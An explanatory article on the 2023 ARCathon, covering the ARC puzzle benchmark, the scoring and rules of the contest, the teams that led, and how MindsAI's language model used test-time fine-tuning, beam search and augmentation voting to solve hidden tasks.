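# The 2023 ARCathon: results, leading teams and the rise of MindsAI

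## What was the ARCathon, and how could a team win it?

The ARCathon was an international programming contest run in 2022 and 2023 by Lab42, a non-profit artificial intelligence laboratory in Davos, Switzerland. Teams wrote programs to solve small puzzles on coloured grids, and Lab42 ranked them by how many puzzles their programs solved from a set that no contestant had seen. The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet, a French software engineer then at Google, released in 2019. Its makers now call it ARC-AGI-1 to tell it apart from two later versions.

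*On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper Chollet published alongside ARC, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By that definition, a program's strength at Go proves little, since developers can make a program good at one game with enough training. ARC is meant to prevent this by giving each task its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples and then apply. People can solve most of the tasks without preparation, while the best programs of 2022 and 2023 solved about three in ten. MindsAI, one of the two teams that shared first place in 2023, trained a language model further on each new task, and most leading ARC teams adopted that method the following year.

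### An ARC task

A task consists of a few solved examples, called demonstration pairs, and at least one test input. Each pair sets an input grid beside its correct output grid. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and every cell has one of ten colours, which the data files store as the digits 0 to 9, with 0 for the black background. Here is an invented task on 3-by-3 grids:

```
Demonstration 1      Demonstration 2      Test
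input    output      input    output      input    output
0 2 0    0 0 0       3 0 0    0 0 0       0 5 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 0 0       0 0 0    0 0 0       6 0 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 2 0       0 0 4    3 0 4       0 0 1    ? ? ?
```

The first pair fits at least two rules. Either the grid is turned upside down, or each coloured cell drops to the bottom of its column. The second pair rules out turning the grid over, because the 4 stays in the bottom row instead of moving to the top. So the cells drop, and the correct answer is two rows of zeros above the row 6 5 1. A program that answered 6 5 0 for the bottom row would get no credit, even though most of its grid was correct.

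Real tasks usually come with three to five demonstration pairs, according to Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, and their rules draw on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and touch, that shapes can rotate or mirror one another, and that things come in countable numbers. Blind guessing is hopeless because a full-sized grid has 900 cells with ten possible colours each, which makes 10<sup>900</sup> possible outputs, and only one is correct. But a program can check a candidate rule against the demonstration pairs before it answers, and most of the strong entries up to 2023 worked by trying very large numbers of candidate rules this way.

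### Why only the hidden tasks counted

ARC has 1,000 tasks. Lab42's *What is ARC?* divides them into 400 training tasks, which are generally easier, 400 evaluation tasks and 200 private tasks. The first public contest used 100 of the private tasks, and those 100 are the hidden test set. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee count only 900 tasks because they leave out the other 100 private ones.

Anyone can download the training and public evaluation sets with their answers. Developers can test their programs on the public evaluation set, but it is useless for ranking teams, because a team can tailor its program to those 400 tasks, even unintentionally, and the tasks may be in a language model's training data. To be scored on the hidden set, contestants had to submit their code, which ran offline under tight computing limits. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee reported results only on the public sets because this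 procedure was so cumbersome.

Scores on the public evaluation set cannot be compared directly with scores on the hidden set. A program that scored 40% on the public set might do worse on the hidden set than a rival that scored 35% there. Chollet had intended all evaluation tasks to be equally hard, but the organisers of ARC Prize, the contest that succeeded the ARCathon in 2024, found signs that the public ones were easier. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives several possible reasons, including leaked answers, programs that fitted the public examples too closely, and the lack of difficulty calibration for either set.

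The hidden set had its own faults. It had 100 tasks, each worth one percentage point. If the tasks are treated as a random sample of all the puzzles Chollet might have created, a program that solves 30 has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a lead of two or three tasks is weak evidence that one program would beat another on fresh puzzles. The set also stayed the same from 2019 onwards. ARC Prize (2024) estimated that there had been around 10,000 submissions over the years and saw some risk of overfitting. A team that keeps whichever version of its program scores higher will slowly tune it to the hidden tasks, even without seeing them. Not every hidden task was a new kind of puzzle, either. Lab42 conceded that some types, such as filling an empty patch in a patterned grid, appeared more than once and occasionally in more than one of the sets.

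### How well people do

Lab42 often compared the programs' scores with a human average, but its figure for that average varied. Daniela Suter gave it as 85% in *Lab42* (2023), an article in the local newspaper, the Davoser Zeitung. Rolf Pfister, the laboratory's head of research, and Daniela Heinen gave it as 80% in *How do we teach AI to think?* (2024), in the same newspaper. Neither article names the study behind its figure or the tasks people attempted.

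Human scores on ARC depend on which tasks people are given. *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong, Lake and colleagues, 2021), the first published study of people solving ARC, used 40 tasks, all from the easier training set. At their launch, ARC Prize's organisers presented 85% as the average human score on the public evaluation set. They withdrew the claim a day later, and ARC Prize (2024) explained that the published tests of people had covered only training tasks. Lab42's 85% may well have the same origin.

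The only direct evidence of how well people do on the hidden tasks comes from two testers, who scored 97% and 98% and together solved all 100. Researchers at New York University later gave the public evaluation tasks to paid online workers. Ten workers tried each task, and at least one of the ten found the answer for 99% of the tasks. This shows that people can solve the tasks, but not how an average person would score. Lab42's comparison of 85% for people with roughly 30% for machines probably mixed easy tasks with hard ones. The gap is still real, and it is wider if the two testers are used as the standard.

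### The contests before 2023

The first public ARC contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. It offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as "icecuber", won with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Sources give his score as 20%, 20.6% or 21%, apparently because they rounded or counted the same result slightly differently. A set of 100 tasks could produce a fractional percentage if some tasks had more than one test input. The runner-up scored 19%.

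Chollet had expected existing methods to do badly, and they did. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) quotes Wind as saying of the winning program, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). ARC Prize later found that the 2020 teams had together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, although no single team had solved much more than 20%. All of those teams had used some form of brute-force search. A team that could combine the answers of several of these programs in an ensemble therefore had room to score well above 20% without inventing anything new.

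Lab42 opened in July 2022. It grew out of the Mindfire Foundation, a Swiss non-profit that dates from 2017 and aims to develop human-level AI. Pascal Kaufmann, the foundation's president, founded the laboratory, and the foundation runs it. Mindfire's *AI for science* traces the laboratory to a gathering of researchers and enthusiasts in Davos in May 2018. Lab42 does much of its work through contests and games open to outsiders, a format that Swissinfo's *Decoding the human brain in Davos* describes as a hub for talent from around the world. Mindfire had already given Chollet its Global Swiss AI Award for 2021.

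Chollet and Lab42 first planned a yearly contest on ARC 2, a larger and more varied set of puzzles that the public would help to write. The contest was to continue until a program solved more than 90% of the private tasks. During the World Economic Forum in May 2022, Lab42 (2022) invited people to register for this "ARC-2 Challenge" by 1 July and promised to carve the names of the most successful participants in stone in the Swiss Alps. But ARC-AGI-2 did not appear until March 2025. Both ARCathons used the hidden tasks from 2019, so their scores can be compared with those from 2020.

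The first ARCathon drew 118 registered teams from 47 countries, and Lab42 chose the winners on 19 January 2023. The Davoser Zeitung reported that first place went to a student at ETH Zurich, second to the Davos company Mirus Software, and third to a Danish developer of iPhone software. The student was Michael Hodel. ARC Prize's history of the contests names him as the 2022 winner, and *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) lists an institute of the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich as an affiliation. A program by James Ainooson, a doctoral student at Vanderbilt University, tied for fourth.

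Before the 2022 ARCathon, the record was 29%, set by a combination of existing programs. After the prize-giving, Lab42 and Hodel built their own combination and raised the record above 30%. This order of events implies that Hodel's winning entry scored below the old record, perhaps far below. *Awesome ARC*, a resource list kept by ARC enthusiasts, credits Hodel with two programs: an ensemble that solves 31 hidden tasks and a solver that manages six. If the six-task solver was the contest entry, the 2022 ranking can hardly have included entries that reused existing code, because Wind's program was free to download and solved 21 tasks by itself. The list dates neither program, so this remains a guess.

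### The rules in 2023

The second ARCathon was more than twice the size of the first, with over 265 teams from 65 countries. ARC Prize's history doesn't list the contest's opening or closing dates.

| Contest | Host | Teams | Prize money on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle challenge, 2020 | Kaggle | 913 | $20,000 |
| ARCathon 2022 | Lab42 | 118 | $100,000 |
| ARCathon 2023 | Lab42 | over 265 | $100,000 |
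| ARC Prize 2024 | ARC Prize, on Kaggle | 1,430 | over $1 million |

A program could submit up to three answers for each test input, and it solved the task if one of them matched the correct grid exactly. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee describe this rule in a paper from February 2024, after the second ARCathon and before ARC Prize, which cut the limit to two. Allowing three answers especially helps an ensemble, which can submit different answers from solvers that disagree. The extra answer makes 2023 scores slightly inflated compared with those from 2024.

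Entrants in 2023, however, had less computing power than those in 2024. They had five hours on a graphics processor weaker than the Nvidia P100, which ARC Prize supplied for twelve hours in 2024. The limit mattered most to teams such as MindsAI, whose program did a lot of computation on every puzzle. ARC Prize said it raised the limit because the best system of 2023, which it credited with 34%, had used all five hours. Part of the rise in scores in 2024 may therefore have come from longer runs on better hardware. Programs also ran without an internet connection, so teams could not send the puzzles to a commercial model such as GPT-4. Any language model in an entry had to be small enough to run on the one processor.

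The 2023 contest seems to have allowed entries that combined other people's published programs, but no published account of the contest quotes a rule to that effect. Lab42 had itself combined existing solvers in early 2023 and presented the result as a record, so it had no objection in principle. Mehran Kazeminia, whose team shared first place with MindsAI, also has an ensemble on the enthusiasts' list, with 31 hidden tasks solved.

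Winners in 2023 also do not seem to have had to publish their code. ARC Prize made this a condition of payment in 2024, and MindsAI, which kept its code private, gave up its claim to a prize. The enthusiasts' list names MindsAI's lead developer, Jack Cole, as the record holder, but it links to none of the team's programs, only to those by Kazeminia, Hodel and others. Outsiders could therefore inspect and rerun some of the leading entries of the period, but for MindsAI's they had to rely on the score and what the team chose to explain.

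### The prizes

Sources agree that each ARCathon had a prize total of $100,000, but agree on few other details about the money. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the total without a breakdown, and ARC Prize's history lists the winners without amounts. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee put the three contests up to 2023 together at "over $100,000", too loose a figure to support or contradict the larger ones. It is unclear how Lab42 divided the 2023 prize among the places, whether some of it depended on reaching a target score, and how much the laboratory paid out.

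In 2024 ARC Prize advertised more than $1 million but awarded a little over $125,000, because most of the money was for a program that reached 85% and none did. If Lab42 tied its prize to a target in the same way, $100,000 was the most it would have paid, and the 2023 winners may have received much less. Some of the reward was ceremonial. Hodel collected the 2022 trophy in Davos at the Global Swiss AI Award, where Kaufmann also honoured Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

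## Who led in 2023, and how did MindsAI's rivals solve the tasks?

MindsAI and Mehran Kazeminia's team tied for first place in the 2023 ARCathon, each solving 30 of the 100 hidden tasks. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) gives 30% as the highest score of the 2022 and 2023 contests. Pfister and Jud both worked at Lab42, so their figure is the closest thing to an official result. Cole and Osman (2025) write in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* that an early version of their system took first place in 2023, but they don't mention the tie.

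The places below first are harder to reconstruct because Lab42 kept a single leaderboard for 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Awesome ARC*, the enthusiasts' list, gives scores on the hidden tasks for 16 programs, but not the contest each score comes from, and some may not come from a contest at all. The list therefore can't be used as the final table for 2023, but it does show the kind of competition MindsAI faced. The four highest scores among those programs, two of 31 and two of 29, all belong to ensembles, and the best program that worked alone dates from 2020.

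### Why the top score is 30, 33 or 34

All the scores below are for the same 100 hidden tasks, so a difference in test sets can't explain why they disagree.

| Hidden tasks solved | Program | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | A combination of 2020 programs | Before January 2023 | Davoser Zeitung |
| About 31 | The 2020 winner and runner-up combined | By April 2023 | *The ConceptARC Benchmark* |
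| 30 | Best entry in the contest | 2023 | Pfister and Jud |
| 33 | Best program before the 2024 contest | By June 2024 | ARC Prize |
| 34 | Cole's program | Early 2024 | *Awesome ARC* |

The most likely explanation is that MindsAI scored 30 in the contest, kept improving its program, and reached 34 by the time Lab42 interviewed Cole in early 2024. The top score of 34 on Lab42's leaderboard would then be more recent than the score that won the contest.

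The origin of the 33 figure is less clear. ARC Prize used it as the starting record for its 2024 contest, although Cole had already reached 34 by then and the organisers elsewhere credited the best system of 2023 with 34%. They may have carried over a figure from the end of 2023, or someone may have counted one task differently. For the 2023 ARCathon itself, 30 is the appropriate figure.

### How much of an advance was it?

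If Michael Hodel's winning entry of 2022 was the six-task solver on the enthusiasts' list, the winning score rose fivefold from 2022 to 2023. Scores that low were not unusual in 2022, when the program described in *MADIL* (2025) solved 2% of the contest's tasks.

The winners of the 2023 contest did not beat the best combination of older programs, finishing level with it or one task short. Lab42 and Hodel had pushed that record above 30% by the end of January 2023, and *The ConceptARC Benchmark* reports, citing Chollet, that about 31% was still the best result on 7 April. MindsAI's later score of 34 beat the record by three tasks.

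A gap of three tasks out of 100 is small compared with the sampling error. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 30 out of 100, this is 4.6 points, so the program's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 39%. If two programs took separate tests of 100 tasks and scored 34 and 31, the standard error of the gap would be about 6.6 points, more than twice the gap itself.

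However, both programs were tested on the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. An unusually hard batch of tasks would lower both scores and leave the gap about the same. Only tasks that one program solves and the other fails add to the uncertainty, because the rest give no evidence about which is better. If the two programs had 20 solved tasks in common, MindsAI would have solved 14 that the ensemble missed, the ensemble would have solved 11 that MindsAI missed, and the standard error of the gap would fall to about 5.0 points. With 25 in common, it would be 3.9. Even if MindsAI had solved everything the ensemble did and three more tasks, a difference that lopsided would arise by chance one time in four between equally good programs.

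Close scores can also hide a real difference. The top two programs of 2020 finished only two tasks apart. When Moskvichev and colleagues ran both on 480 new, easier test inputs, the winner got 51% right on average and the runner-up 28%.

ARC is supposed to measure how well a program handles puzzles it hasn't seen, and the contest could not show whether MindsAI or the best ensembles were better at this. The scores of 34 and 31 show only which did better on those 100 tasks.

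### How program search solves a task

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, Johan Sokrates Wind's winning 2020 program set the dominant style of ARC solvers for the next three years. It had 142 hand-made grid operations. One splits a grid into objects, meaning connected groups of coloured cells. Others rotate or mirror a grid, and another picks the object with the most non-black cells. The program searched for a sequence of these operations that turned every demonstration input into its output.

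Take an invented task whose rule is "find the largest object and mirror it". One demonstration might go like this:

```
Input          Largest object    Mirrored (= output)
0 0 0 0 7      3 0               0 3
3 0 0 0 0      3 3               3 3
3 3 0 0 0
```

The program starts from the input grid and applies each of its operations. None of the results matches the output, so it applies the operations again to those results, and then again. At the third step, the sequence "split into objects, keep the largest, mirror" produces the right grid. But so does "split into objects, keep the largest, rotate a quarter-turn left", because this shape looks the same either way. The program then checks both sequences against the other demonstration pairs. If the largest object in the next pair is three cells wide and two tall, a quarter-turn gives a grid of the wrong dimensions, so only the mirroring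 sequence fits. The program runs that sequence on the test input and submits the result. If several sequences fit all the pairs but give different answers, it can submit up to three.

With 142 operations, there are about 20,000 sequences of two, 2.9 million of three and 407 million of four, so Wind's program used rules of thumb to decide where to search. The runner-up had only 50 operations and used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising sequences and varies them to produce new ones.

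Both programs also altered the tasks so that each operation could solve more of them. Flipping all of a task's grids along the diagonal turns rows into columns, so an operation that extends lines sideways can solve a task that requires extending them downwards. Swapping colours helps in a similar way.

ARC suits this method unusually well. Pfister and Jud point out that a small, fixed set of operations can express the rules, and that a program can test a rule on the demonstration pairs before giving an answer. Most problems outside ARC have neither feature, so they think success by mass trial and error is little evidence of general intelligence. Cole and Osman doubt that search works well even for ARC, since a few basic concepts already allow a nearly infinite number of transformations.

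The scores up to 2023 fit both views. Search solved a fair number of tasks and then stalled, and it was much better at some kinds of rule than others. In the tests by Moskvichev and colleagues, Wind's program solved 77% of the puzzles about extending something to a boundary, but only 23% of those about copying. People solved more than 90% of each kind.

### Why combinations of old programs did so well

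The winning and second-placed programs of 2020 used different operations and search methods, so they solved partly different tasks. The winner solved 21 tasks alone and the runner-up 19, while together they solved about 31. They therefore had at most about nine solved tasks in common, and each solved ten or more that the other missed. Phil Dhingra's ensemble combined the winner with the third-placed program, which also solved 19 tasks alone. The ensemble solved 29, so the overlap between these two programs was probably a little larger.

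The three-answer rule made combining programs cheap, since giving a spare answer to a second solver cost nothing when the first one was right.

An ensemble probably could not have solved all 49 of the hidden tasks that the 2020 teams had solved between them. With so many teams, some of those tasks may have been solved by a lucky guess or by an operation that helped with only one puzzle. An ensemble of every team's program would also have produced far more candidate answers than the three it could submit, with no reliable way to choose among them. Two programs were enough to solve 31 of the 49, and each solver added after that solved fewer new tasks and produced more wrong answers to sift out.

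Kazeminia's ensemble belongs to this family. It has 31 solved tasks on the enthusiasts' list, one more than the best official score. Its title, "arc2023-end-to-end-v7", links it to the 2023 season, and the extra task may come from a version that ran after the contest. Hodel's ensemble, also with 31, may well be the combination that set the record in January 2023, since Hodel set that record with about the same score. Nothing suggests that either ensemble contained a new idea for solving ARC tasks. Both did well through good engineering, using parts that had been free to download since 2020.

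ARC Prize concluded from the 49% that a large share of the hidden tasks can be solved by brute force and are a poor measure of general intelligence. Most of the 31 tasks the ensembles solved were of this kind. MindsAI's 30 may have been too, but the tasks are secret, so outsiders can't check.

### Programs that worked alone

Solvers written from scratch usually did far worse. Simon Strandgaard's program, loda-rust, solved eight hidden tasks. Strandgaard also prompted GPT-4 and similar language models, which solved 39 of the 800 public tasks. ARC Prize later thanked Strandgaard for serving as an ambassador for the ARC community and for producing a lot of open-source code.

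Sébastien Ferré, a computer scientist at the University of Rennes, tried to make the search smarter. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (Ferré, 2023) presents a program that describes the grids in terms of the objects in them, instead of chaining operations together. It chooses the description that lets it write down all the examples most briefly. This follows the minimum description length principle, which holds that a good theory of some data compresses it. If every output contains the same red square, for instance, stating that once is shorter than listing the square's cells each time.

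Such a search explores a few promising lines in depth, whereas Wind's searched broadly. It is fast, and the descriptions it finds resemble the ones people give, but it solved few hidden tasks. The list credits Ferré's program with three, so a team that wanted to place well in 2023 was better off downloading Wind's code. *MADIL* reports a rise from 2% in 2022 to 7% at ARC Prize 2024, with solutions in under a minute on one ordinary processor.

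### Michael Hodel's language for ARC

Hodel's best-known contribution before 2024 was a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language for writing ARC rules. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Domain Specific Language for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-DSL-LLM)*, the page of a later adaptation, the language was meant to express the rule of any ARC task with few operations, each useful for many tasks. To show that this was possible, Hodel wrote programs in it by hand for all 400 training tasks.

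Yet the enthusiasts' list credits the DSL with only six hidden tasks. Hodel had seen the 400 training tasks and had worked out and written down each rule himself, but on a hidden task the computer has to find the rule, which a language doesn't do by itself. In *arc dsl*, a page of notes on Hodel's code, Santilli found the language and the manual solutions but no sign of a program search.

Adding a search would have been difficult. Hodel later wrote a second set of programs in the DSL, and half of them use 18 or more operations. With only 100 operations to choose from, there are 10<sup>36</sup> sequences of that length. The original solutions may be shorter, because the later programs had to handle a wider range of grids, but even ten steps would give 10<sup>20</sup> sequences. General-purpose operations are more elegant, but they make programs longer. Wind's operations solved 21 tasks, probably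 because several of them did a lot in one step, which kept the sequences short enough to find.

It is unclear how Hodel used the DSL to solve six hidden tasks. Hodel may have searched over short programs, or may have tried all 400 finished programs on each hidden task to see whether one fit its demonstration pairs. The second method would work whenever a hidden task repeated a rule from the training set.

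The language helped other researchers more than it helped its author's contest score. *Capturing Sparks of Abstraction for the ARC Challenge* (2024) calls it an "extraordinary contribution" and builds on the DSL and the 400 solutions. ARC-DSL-LLM is a rewrite of the code meant to be easier for language models to read.

### RE-ARC

In April 2024, after the second ARCathon, Hodel published RE-ARC, a set of programs that produce new examples for the 400 training tasks. Each task comes with only a few demonstration pairs, which is very little data for training a neural network. RE-ARC can make at least 10,000 different examples of each task, and usually far more.

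Each task has a generator and a verifier. For a rule like "every coloured cell drops to the bottom of its column", the generator would randomly pick the grid's height and width, then the number of coloured cells, their colours and their positions, and build an input grid and its output. The verifier, a separate program written in the DSL, computes the output from the input alone. If the two outputs differ, the example is discarded. For a typical task, this produces about 1,000 checked examples a second.

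Hodel made the examples as varied as each rule allowed. For example, if a task's original grids were all ten cells wide for no particular reason, the generator varies the width. Users can control the difficulty by restricting the ranges from which a generator draws its numbers, so that a model can train on small grids with few objects and then be given large, crowded ones. Hodel wanted most people who had seen only the original examples to be able to solve any new one within three guesses, but did not guarantee it. In six tasks, the verifier fails on one of the original examples, and in another five the originals contained errors or Hodel slightly changed the rule.

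RE-ARC supplies more examples of 400 known rules, but the hidden tasks test new ones. Hodel acknowledged this, calling generalising to different tasks "much more relevant" than generalising to harder examples of the same task. Researchers have since used RE-ARC to study which rules neural networks can learn. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) sorted RE-ARC's tasks by how well they suit transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and classed 35.3% of them as poorly suited.

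## How did MindsAI's language model solve new puzzles?

Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who developed MindsAI's 2023 entry, trained a language model on a large collection of puzzles and other text, then had it train further on each hidden task before answering. Rival programs instead searched for a rule that fitted the demonstration pairs. Osman and Cole later wrote up the method at Tufa Labs, a research laboratory in Zurich.

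Neural networks had done poorly on ARC, and no deep learning entry scored above 1% in the 2020 Kaggle contest. The usual explanation is that a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, stop changing when training ends. The network can then apply only patterns it has already learned, but the hidden tasks are meant to require new ones. Cole and Osman reply that deep learning owes its successes to both the network and the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce errors. If the optimiser keeps running during the test, the network can still learn new patterns.

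### Writing a task as text

A language model takes in text, so MindsAI wrote each grid as rows of digits with a space between rows. A few keywords mark which grid is which. The earlier example of the falling cells would look roughly like this, with line breaks added:

```
solve: train input1 020 000 000 output1 000 000 020
       input2 300 000 004 output2 000 000 304
       test tinput1 050 600 001 toutput1
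```

The model should continue with 000 000 651.

This format hides the shape of the grid. In a grid 30 cells wide, two cells that touch vertically are 31 characters apart in the text, and the model has to learn from examples that they are neighbours. The format evidently mattered to the team, which tried about 20 ways of laying out the data, according to *State of the art*, a rival competitor's notes on a June 2024 interview.

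The text can also get long, since three demonstration pairs and a test input make seven grids, or up to 6,300 digits. MindsAI therefore chose LongT5, a version of Google's T5 language model built for long inputs.

LongT5 has an encoder, which processes the whole task, and a decoder, which then writes the answer piece by piece. When the encoder processes a piece of text, it can use everything before and after it. GPT-type models have only a decoder, which can use only what came earlier. When such a model processes the first input grid, it has no information about the output grid that follows, so it can't determine which features of the input matter.

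Cole and Osman report that decoder-only models of similar size did substantially worse, but they give no scores. They could not tell whether the cause was the one-way reading or some other difference between the designs. The encoder was probably helpful but not necessary. The third-placed entry in ARC Prize 2024 used a small decoder-only model, and *Solution Summary* reports that one version solved 33 hidden tasks with the same test-time methods.

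Processing all the pairs together matters more for some rules than for others. For example, a task might mirror red objects horizontally and blue objects vertically. A network that summarises each pair separately and averages the summaries may blur the two rules into one. Cole and Osman think this weakness held back several earlier neural approaches to ARC.

### Answering without a program

MindsAI's model predicts the output grid directly, an approach called transduction. Program search, which finds a rule first, is a form of induction.

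Cole and Osman argue that predicting the output grid directly is easier than writing a program to produce it. Most people can solve an ARC task faster than they can write a program for it, because a program has to spell out every step and work on any valid input. In the team's early trials, models that wrote code did worse than models that wrote grids.

A serious drawback of direct prediction is that the predicted grid can't be tested on the demonstration pairs, as a rule found by program search can. MindsAI instead used voting to tell good answers from bad ones.

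### What the model learned before the contest

MindsAI started with LongT5, a language model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on a mixture of language, code and puzzles. The language data included short stories, reading-comprehension questions and mathematics problems. Some datasets paired questions with pictures.

Training on code raised ARC scores more than training on other text did. Cole and Osman suggest this is because code forces a model to use context. A reader can often guess how a paragraph ends from general knowledge, but the next line of a program may depend on a variable defined 50 lines earlier. The right output for an ARC task similarly depends on details in the demonstration pairs. Cole and Osman give no scores for this comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

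Some of the training puzzles were altered tasks from the public ARC set and *ConceptARC*, and others came from generators. One generator picked operations at random, including some of the hand-written ones from Wind's 2020 search program, and applied them to grids. MindsAI trained the model both to name the operations and to produce the output grid, which worked better than training on either alone. Other generators produced damaged patterns to repair, counting exercises and cellular automata, in which each cell changes according to the colours of its neighbours.

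Ambiguous puzzles were a problem in training. The first pair of the falling-cells task, for instance, would be ambiguous by itself. A model trained on many such puzzles with "drop" as the answer learns to default to dropping when the rule is unclear, when it should learn to look for a second pair that settles the question. MindsAI therefore gave its generated puzzles more evidence than they strictly needed.

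Cole and Osman say that this preparation taught the model general habits, such as preferring simple rules and checking a rule against all the pairs. It did not have to cover every rule in the hidden set, but it had to teach the model even that each example has an input and an output. A programmer who writes a search program builds these assumptions in by hand.

### Training on the test task itself

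Test-time fine-tuning (TTFT), which the team called "active inference" in interviews, uses a task's demonstration pairs as training data. This is possible because the pairs include correct answers, even though the answer to the test input remains secret.

Take a task with three demonstration pairs, A, B and C. The program removes C and makes a smaller task, with A and B as demonstrations and C's input as the test. It knows the right answer, which is C's output. Holding out A or B instead gives two more tasks, for a total of three. The two remaining pairs can come in either order, which makes six versions. The program can also turn all the grids by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, with or without a reflection. These eight positions bring the total to

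3 × 2 × 8 = 48 versions.

Swapping the colours in a four-colour task gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible assignments, which brings the total to about 242,000 versions.

All of these versions still come from three pairs, so they add no evidence about the rule. They are meant to keep the model from memorising three answers. If the cells drop in the original, they slide sideways in a version turned by 90 degrees, so the model has to take the direction from the demonstrations to do well on both. The transformations may matter more than holding out pairs. In *Iteration 4. Test time fine-tuning* (2024), a competitor's replication with another model, holding out pairs alone raised accuracy on public tasks from 6.5% to 7.2%, while adding the transformations raised it to 16.8%.

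For each version, the model predicts the held-out grid, and the program measures the error with the usual loss for language models:

loss = −Σ log *p*<sub>t</sub>

Here *p*<sub>t</sub> is the probability the model gave to the correct piece of text at step *t*. The loss is zero if the model gave every correct piece a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. The optimiser then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. After a short round of these updates, the model gets the full task, with all three demonstration pairs and the real test input, and writes its answer.

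MindsAI updated every weight in the model. Methods that need less compute adjust only a small set of added weights, but the team considered full updates simpler and more reliable. Cole and Osman don't give the number of training steps. *Solution Summary* describes a replication that trained a separate copy of the model for each task, using about 300 steps.

### Why a little extra training helps

Cole and Osman offer two explanations. The first is that the model may start with the wrong interpretation of a task. Suppose the rule is to pick the colour of the line that crosses no other line, and in most of the pairs this is also the thinnest line. A model that settles on "thinnest" will process every grid for thickness and may lose the information about crossings. If a pair where the thinnest line is the wrong choice is held out, the model makes an error, and the optimiser changes the weights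 so that the model processes the grids differently. If the thinnest line were right in every pair, more training would not correct the model, because it would make no error.

The other explanation is that a small gain in accuracy on one particular rule can turn many near misses into solved tasks. A model can find the right rule and still fail the task by getting a cell or two wrong. If it gets each cell right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 100-cell grid without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per cell, it succeeds 90% of the time.

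Both explanations are plausible, but Cole and Osman did not test them separately. One way to separate them would be to count how many of the failures before TTFT were wrong in only a few cells.

### Beam search

The decoder writes a grid one piece at a time and cannot change earlier pieces. If it always takes the most likely next piece, one early mistake can ruin the answer. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several unfinished answers and dropping the least likely ones as it goes.

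Suppose the model needs to write the row 6 5 1. For the first cell, it gives 0 a probability of 0.55 and 6 a probability of 0.45, so always choosing the most likely piece would start the row with 0. But the best continuation after 0 has a probability of only 0.3, so the whole row has a probability of 0.55 × 0.3, or about 0.17. After 6, the continuation 5 1 has a probability of 0.8, so that row has a probability of 0.45 × 0.8, or 0.36. A beam search that keeps both beginnings finds the more probable row.

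This works if a wrong start leaves the model uncertain about what comes next. Cole and Osman think it usually does, though they accept that a model can be confidently wrong.

### Voting on the answer

The last step is AIRV, short for Augment, Inference, Reverse-augmentation and Vote. The program makes rotated and reflected copies of the task, has the model solve each one, and returns the predicted grids to the original orientation. It then submits the grids that occur most often.

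Imagine eight copies of the task with the falling cells. After the program has turned the answers back, their bottom rows are:

| Bottom row | Copies |
|---|---|
| 6 5 1 (correct) | 3 |
| 6 5 0 | 1 |
| 0 5 1 | 1 |
| 6 0 1 | 1 |
| 5 6 1 | 1 |
| 6 1 5 | 1 |

The model got five of the eight copies wrong, but the correct grid still won with three votes because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If the model had a 40% chance of solving each copy, independently of the others, and never made the same mistake twice, the correct grid would come up at least twice, and so win, 89% of the time.

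In practice, the model's mistakes are not independent. If it wrongly infers that the rule is to turn the grid upside down, it may make the same error in four copies, and the wrong grid will then win the vote. AIRV is better at filtering out occasional errors than at correcting a wrongly inferred rule, which TTFT is supposed to fix.

Beam search never produces the same answer twice for one copy of a puzzle, so an answer gets more than one vote only when the model produces it for more than one copy.

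### How much each part contributed

Cole and Osman tested the parts on the 100 hidden tasks, with two hours on a single P100 graphics processor and two attempts per task. That left an average of 72 seconds per task, including any training. They used three sizes of LongT5. The base model received the full training, while the small and large models trained on only about a tenth of the data.

| Model | Alone | With AIRV | With TTFT and AIRV |
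|---|---|---|---|
| Small, partly trained | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Base, fully trained | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Large, partly trained | 10 | 18 | 26 |

For the base model, AIRV raised the score from 5 to 13, a factor of 2.6, and adding TTFT raised it to 39, a further factor of 3. Cole and Osman write these gains as "260%" and "300%", which express each new score as a percentage of the previous one. The increases are 160% and 200%. TTFT multiplied the small model's score by 2.4 and the large model's by about 1.4.

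With TTFT, the base model solved 39 tasks instead of 13. Even if the two versions solved none of the same tasks, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials. The evidence for the large model's gain of eight tasks is weaker, and its strength depends on how many tasks both versions solved.

In the June 2024 interview, the team gave a more extreme example. According to the notes in *State of the art*, a model trained on RE-ARC, Michael Hodel's example generator, would score about 1% on the test set, and active inference would raise that to 23%. Ordinary training on known rules prepared the model to learn new ones quickly, even though it achieved little by itself.

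The comparison between the three models is harder to interpret, because they differ in both size and training data. Without TTFT, the large model did better than the base model despite training on a tenth of the data, so size helps there. With TTFT, the base model scored 39 and the large model 26. Cole and Osman conclude that long training beforehand makes TTFT more effective. They suggest that basic knowledge about ARC is stored in the network's early layers, which leaves more room for learning the new rule.

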